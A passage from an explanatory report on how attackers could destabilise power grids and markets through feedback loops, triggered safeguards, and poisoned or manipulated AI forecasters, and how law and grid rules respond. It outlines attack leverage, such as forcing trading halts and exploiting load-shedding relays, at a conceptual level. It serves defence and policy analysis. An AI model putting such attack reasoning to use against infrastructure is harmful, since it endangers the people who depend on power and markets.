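Adding reserve does little to contain a growing oscillation. If each swing is 20% larger than the last, doubling the reserve covers about four more swings. The operator still has to break the feedback loop or add damping.

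### Splitting the grid into islands

An operator can also separate a grid into islands, parts that run independently, so that a failure in one does not spread to the others. During the Iberian blackout, the lines linking Spain to France and Morocco disconnected 24 seconds after the first major loss of generation. According to ENTSO-E, a small area of southern France briefly lost power and the rest of the European grid was undisturbed.

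Separation protected the neighbouring countries but did not keep the power on in Spain and Portugal. A separated region, or island, keeps running only if it can balance its own supply and demand. A region that uses 3,000 megawatts, generates 2,700 and imports the rest has to shed a tenth of its demand as soon as it separates. An island is also more sensitive to further disturbances. The 700-megawatt jump from the chargers is 2.3% of demand on a grid of 30,000 megawatts, but 23% on an island of 3,000.

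Islanding can stop a feedback attack if the attacker reads a signal in one island and changes something in another. The attacker's data may still cross the boundary, but the electrical effect can't, which breaks the loop. If the attacker's whole loop lies inside one island, separation limits how far the effects spread but leaves that island unstable. Operators would need to choose the boundaries before an attack, when they can't know where the loop will be.

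### Going back to manual control

In manual fallback, people take over control from a compromised program. This suits processes that change slowly, because staff have time to notice and correct mistakes. Some US utilities ran their water plants by hand after the July 2026 attacks, and storage tanks give staff that time.

Manual control works much less well in a fast electrical failure, such as the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025. Spanish operators lower high voltage with devices called shunt reactors, which staff must switch on or off individually. Staff had disconnected some of them during oscillations earlier that day, when the voltage was low. ENTSO-E found that only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and that staff could not switch in the rest in time. The first major loss of generation came at 12:32:57 and the next two followed within 20 seconds, too quickly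 for any operator to assess each loss and choose a response before the next.

Automatic load shedding was fast enough but could not stop this kind of collapse, so operators had to restore the supply afterwards. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (UK Energy Research Centre, 2026) reports that it took around 17 hours for the last customers to get power back.

### Trading halts

Financial markets break feedback loops by halting trading. A halt gives people time to check whether news is true and stops programs from reacting to one another's sales. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%.

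Individual shares have narrower limits, which regulators introduced after the flash crash. *Cornerstone Analysis of the Impact of Straddle States on Options Market Quality* (2016), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how they work. For most of the day, a large company's shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the last five minutes. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

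#### The morning of 24 August 2015

These halts faced a severe test on 24 August 2015, when US share prices fell sharply at the start of trading. Exchange-traded funds had some of the worst trouble. Each fund holds a basket of investments, often shares, and trades like a share itself. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket, but to do so they need current prices for the investments in it.

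Many of those prices were missing. The main findings of the SEC staff's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, include the slow start at the New York Stock Exchange, which opens some shares by hand on volatile days. Five minutes after trading began, the exchange had opened only 38% of its companies in the S&P 500. The others were trading elsewhere, but without an official opening price.

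InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* links these delays, a safeguard against panic selling, to the rapid fall in fund prices. The fall then triggered further safeguards, and there were 1,278 trading halts that day. Of these, 1,058 affected 327 exchange-traded products, while four-fifths of such products had no halts.

The delays, themselves a safeguard, also weakened another safeguard, the market-wide halt. The S&P 500 index used the previous Friday's closing price for any New York share that had not yet opened. If every share had fallen by 8% but a third of the index still used old prices, the index would show a fall of only 5.3%. On the day, it showed a maximum fall of 5.2%, while the largest fund that tracks it fell by 7.8%. The market-wide halt requires a 7% fall in the index, so it did not take effect.

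However, late openings cannot explain all of the volatility. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index was also extremely volatile, although every Nasdaq share had opened on time. Traders were offering to buy and sell far less than usual, which makes prices move further even without halts.

#### Do halts spread trouble or stop it?

The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compared three funds that track the S&P 500. Trading in one fund was halted twice, and between the halts the gap separating its buying and selling prices widened to more than 250 times normal, while the gap for the two funds without halts widened about sixfold. Options (contracts to buy or sell at a set price) on funds with halts also spent longer without firm offers, even excluding the time when trading was suspended.

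This pattern fits the idea that halts spread trouble, but a fund already in trouble is also more likely to have a halt. The consultants called their work exploratory. Their earlier study of options tried to separate the two explanations by comparing shares that reached their price limit with shares that came within 1% of it. Options trading deteriorated about equally in both groups, either because of the price movement itself or because traders withdrew when they expected a limit to take effect.

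Evidence from London supports halts. In *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers*, Brugler, Linton and colleagues (2018) studied 600 shares in July and August 2011. They compared the rest of the market when one share was halted with the rest of the market when a share came close to a halt. After a halt, the volatility of other shares was about half a standard deviation lower, and trading costs fell slightly. They caution that their data include no market-wide crisis as severe as August 2015.

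A halt may therefore calm the market when the problem is confined to one share, but cause difficulties when traders need that share's price to value many other things. The prospect of a halt may also cause problems. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled investors who fear being unable to sell during a market-wide halt. As the market nears the threshold that triggers a halt, these investors sell sooner, which pushes prices closer to it, a pattern known as the magnet effect. US futures prices from 2013 to 2020 broadly matched the model, with volatility rising faster as the market neared a halt.

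In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide trading halt with a threshold of 5%. The halt took effect on two of its first four trading days, and the authorities then abandoned it. Kim, Suardi and Zhao concluded in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halt delayed the market in finding new prices and added to volatility.

US regulators kept their trading halts but revised them. A change in July 2016 gave shares with no opening trade a more reliable starting price for setting their price limits. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) found that these shares then had fewer halts, but more long periods in which some offers were outside the limits and nobody could accept them. An order in the Federal Register (2017) approved a new procedure for reopening trading after a pause.

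### Safeguards that an attacker can trigger

Any automatic safeguard may let an attacker do more harm by triggering it than they could do directly. Suppose a grid's relays cut off 1,500 megawatts of demand when the frequency falls below a limit, and on a difficult evening another 400 megawatts of demand would push the frequency below that limit. An attacker who controls 400 megawatts of demand can then cause an outage almost four times that size. The cut also leaves the grid with a surplus of 1,100 megawatts, which raises the frequency and may cause generators to disconnect.

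Smaller steps reduce this leverage. If the relays cut 300 megawatts at a time and checked the frequency after each cut, two steps would be enough. But the checks take time, and there may not be enough time if the grid has really lost a large power station.

*Analysis of Cascading Failures Due to Dynamic Load-Altering Attacks* (2023) simulated how a grid's emergency responses follow one another during an attack. The grid was most vulnerable to small changes in demand in quick succession and to very large changes far apart. The vulnerability to small, rapid changes suggests that a defence designed for one big shock may not be enough, since each response can alter the conditions for the next.

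The same risk applies to the classifier that chooses which loads to cut. False readings that resemble a growing oscillation could lead an operator to cut off customers when nothing is wrong. Limiting the response to one load keeps the harm close to that of an ordinary local outage, though an attacker could repeat the attack.

In a market, an attacker could try to force a trading halt with false news or false orders. The false Associated Press tweet in 2013 moved the Dow by nearly 1%, far short of the 7% fall in the S&P 500 that would halt the whole US market. A single share with a 5% limit is easier to halt, and if the magnet effect applies, an attacker may only have to bring the price near the limit before other sellers push it the rest of the way. The London exchange reduces one incentive for manipulation by adding a random 0 to 30 seconds to each suspension, because someone who wants to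 distort the reopening price with false orders can't know exactly when to place them.

Moving a threshold further away makes a safeguard harder to trigger but lets a real failure go further before the safeguard acts. Hui Chen, one of the researchers behind the magnet-effect study, suggests that regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. A grid operator could similarly require both a low frequency and matching readings from independent instruments before a large power cut. An attacker would then have to falsify several signals at once, but a broken instrument could delay an urgent cut.

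## What laws and official guidance require

British law requires car chargers to start after a random delay, and US rules halt trading when prices fall sharply. Both limit sudden collective reactions, whatever the cause. Rules about forecasts themselves are less advanced, and in December 2026 the official texts closest to addressing deliberate destabilisation were voluntary, not yet in force or limited to certain kinds of equipment.

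### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Annex III of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, lists uses that count as high-risk and so carry extra duties. As enacted in 2024, the list includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A component counts as a safety component if it has a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property.

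Whether a demand forecaster qualifies is debatable. A bad forecast can lead to load shedding, which endangers some people, but reserve capacity and control room operators normally prevent this. The entry does not mention weather services or financial markets.

Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, systems that qualify must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Backup and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. The systems must also resist outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities to change their outputs. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and adversarial inputs.

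The article sets no limit on how much an attack may change a forecast. It leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

#### The clause on feedback loops

One sentence of the article addresses feedback loops, but only in high-risk systems that continue to learn in service. Their developers must eliminate or reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and deal with any such loops that remain.

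The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* illustrates the clause with a recruitment system that is biased against one group of applicants. Retraining the system on its own decisions increases the bias.

A growing oscillation is different from bias. In the earlier retraining example, the attacker made the forecast's errors run 1, −1.02, 1.04 and −1.06 gigawatts. These average about −0.01, so the forecast has almost no bias in the statistical sense, even though its swings are growing. The restriction to systems that continue to learn also leaves out forecasters with a fixed formula, which can be part of the same feedback loop if they take yesterday's demand as an input and customers react to their forecasts.

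On its plain wording, the clause is about biased outputs, and physical instability fits better under the general duty of resilience. A court might read "biased" more broadly. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes feedback loops generally, as cases where a model's outputs change the data it later receives, which is close to performative prediction.

None of this applies yet to AI in critical infrastructure. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period for systems already on the market, so a forecasting system that an operator installs now may stay outside the rules after that date.

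### Attacks without an official name

Article 15 lists several attacks on AI. The US standards institute, NIST, published a fuller list in its 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. For predictive models, the main classes are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks.

| What the attacker does | Name in Article 15 | NIST class |
|---|---|---|
| Alters a model's live inputs | Adversarial example, or model evasion | Evasion |
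| Corrupts training records | Data poisoning | Poisoning |
| Tampers with a pre-trained model that a developer builds on | Model poisoning | Poisoning |
| Sends customers false or late prices | None | None |
| Switches many devices together | None | None |
| Adds a feedback loop that makes a grid unstable | None | None |

Both lists describe attacks on a model. The attacks in the last three rows can instead change what the model is used to predict, leaving the model and its data intact. False data injection counts as evasion if the false readings mislead an AI model, but the original attack by Liu and colleagues targeted a conventional calculation.

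A company could therefore test its forecaster against every attack on either list without learning how it would behave during a load-altering attack.

### Advice for operators that use AI

On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and covers live control as well as software design.

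The agencies advise operators to know where their training data are stored, control who can change them, and guard against deliberate and accidental poisoning. They acknowledge that good sensor data are hard to collect, especially from equipment spread over many sites.

They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. They also suggest training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

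The advice on fallback is to set thresholds in advance. If the AI system's performance drops below them, the operator returns to conventional automation or manual control.

This would help against many wrong forecasts, but it might not stop an unstable one. In the retraining example, the obvious fallback is to assume that the next period's demand will equal the last period's. That rule produced the swings, so with the attacker present they would keep growing by 2% a round. A fallback based on average demand in earlier years would break the feedback loop, because it doesn't depend on the last forecast.

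An error threshold may also trigger late. If the operator switches over only when the error reaches 3 gigawatts, an initial error of 1 gigawatt takes 56 rounds to reach that level. Checking for errors that alternate in sign and keep growing could give a warning much sooner.

The agencies include the wider danger in their table of risks, which lists cascading failure "due to tighter coupling of actions" when AI makes decisions by itself. But the advice that follows is mostly about what each operator should do with its own system.

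### Grid rules for data centres

North American grid authorities have gone further, mainly in response to accidents. Large data centres have suddenly cut their demand during disturbances, and NERC (2026) told its members that planning studies had not predicted these drops. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) also reports significant oscillations that develop within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to react.

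NERC's alert *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, issued on 4 May 2026, set out seven actions for grid companies. The companies had to report what they were doing about each of the actions, but faced no penalty for not taking them.

Four of the actions bear directly on destabilisation:

- Planners should work out how much more load an area can take before voltage or frequency becomes unstable, and identify areas where data centres could cause instability.
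- They should collect details of how each site behaves, including how fast its demand can change and what it does during a disturbance.
- A change of use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training, should trigger a new study.
- Grid companies should install recorders that capture a site's behaviour during disturbances. Investigators of the Iberian blackout lacked such recordings from some power plants.

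None of the seven actions mentions an attacker. This omission matters more for the studies than for the recorders, because a planner who considers only credible accidents may leave out the case where someone times a swing in demand to match the grid's natural oscillation.

Binding rules may follow. In July, FERC, the US federal energy regulator, ordered NERC to submit reliability standards for computational loads by the end of the year (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). The drafts that NERC (2026) opened for comment cover connection studies and modelling data, communication with operators, and protection and monitoring. They passed their final ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational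 Load Reliability Requirements*). The standards need FERC's approval to take effect.

The draft standards that Walton describes apply to computing sites of 50 megawatts or more, connected at 100 kilovolts or above. Fourteen 50-megawatt sites can together switch 700 megawatts of load. So can 100,000 car chargers of 7 kilowatts each, but the standards would not cover them. Most load-altering attacks in the simulations used household devices.

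PJM, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest and along the East Coast, has proposed its own rules. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* reports that, after an incident on 22 July 2026, PJM wants large computing sites to "ride through" brief disturbances by staying connected. This should reduce accidental losses of demand, but it would not stop an attacker who controls a site from switching it off.

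NERC also has cybersecurity standards. NERC's (2026) agenda for a mid-year board meeting includes the adoption of a revised standard on monitoring operators' internal networks. This monitoring could reveal an intruder in a control room's network, but not false data from an outside weather service or a false message to customers.

### Duties that end at the company gate

Most of these duties apply to each company separately, but instability can arise when two systems that are stable on their own react to the same signal. Suppose two companies each run a fleet of batteries that corrects surpluses and shortages on a small grid, and each fleet overcorrects by 10%.

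| Step | One fleet | Both fleets |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 MW surplus | 10 MW surplus |
| After 1 correction | 1 MW shortage | 12 MW shortage |
| After 2 corrections | 0.1 MW surplus | 14.4 MW surplus |

Each fleet would pass a test on its own because it removes 90% of the error at each step. Together, they overreact like the controller in the first section. Article 15 requires resilience to interaction with other systems, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for testing the two fleets together.

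Grid rules come closer, because a regional planner studies many large sites at once. But authority is still divided. In October 2026, PJM began a registry of large loads, which lets it see where they are. Its original plan would have let it cut off big new users first in an emergency unless they had arranged extra power. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that FERC rejected that part and left the order of cuts to the states.

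The rules also differ between regions. Six US grid operators filed proposals for large loads in late 2026, and Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds no single national approach among them. A common feature is a flexible service for customers that can reduce their use on request. This helps operators contain a shortage, but it also makes more demand respond to a signal that an attacker might forge.

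### The case for system-wide stress tests

A system-wide stress test would simulate the same hostile scenario for several operators together, including each company's automatic responses. It would expose the problem with the two battery fleets, which separate tests cannot. The load losses that NERC's members failed to predict suggest that existing studies leave out important behaviour, and Thapa and colleagues found that research testbeds usually model only one system. Of these texts, NERC's request for studies of instability comes closest to such a test, but it covers only the grid and only computing sites.

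The amount of work required is a serious objection. If ten companies each have three plausible settings, there are 59,049 combinations. At an hour per simulation, one computer would need almost seven years to try them all for a single scenario. The models also need constant updating as sites grow or change use. When NERC asked grid companies about large computing sites, it found that they generally lacked adequate processes and methods for managing the risks.

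A testing programme that costs 10 million dollars a year would pay for itself if it cut the annual chance of a billion-dollar failure by one percentage point. Nobody knows yet whether it would, but the tests would also find weaknesses that cause accidents.

The secrecy objection is harder to answer because a good stress test lists the conditions in which a grid is most fragile. The successful attacker in Jafari and colleagues' simulation relied on this kind of knowledge. CISA and its partners also warn that attackers can use centralised operational data to do more targeted damage.

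NERC's alert offers a partial model. Companies report to NERC, which gives FERC anonymised, combined results and protects confidential details. However, outside researchers can't check the work.

A simpler first test would require only one number from each company, the maximum gain of its system, and would avoid running thousands of simulations. By the small gain theorem, a stable grid with a peak gain of 10 stays stable if the loops added to it are stable and have a combined gain below 0.1. If five companies react to the same signal at the same point, and each has a stable system with a gain of at most 0.015, their combined gain cannot exceed 0.075. The test is strict and would reject some safe combinations, which could then go on to a detailed study. Each maximum gain must cover everything the equipment can do, because an attacker who takes over a fleet won't keep to its normal settings.
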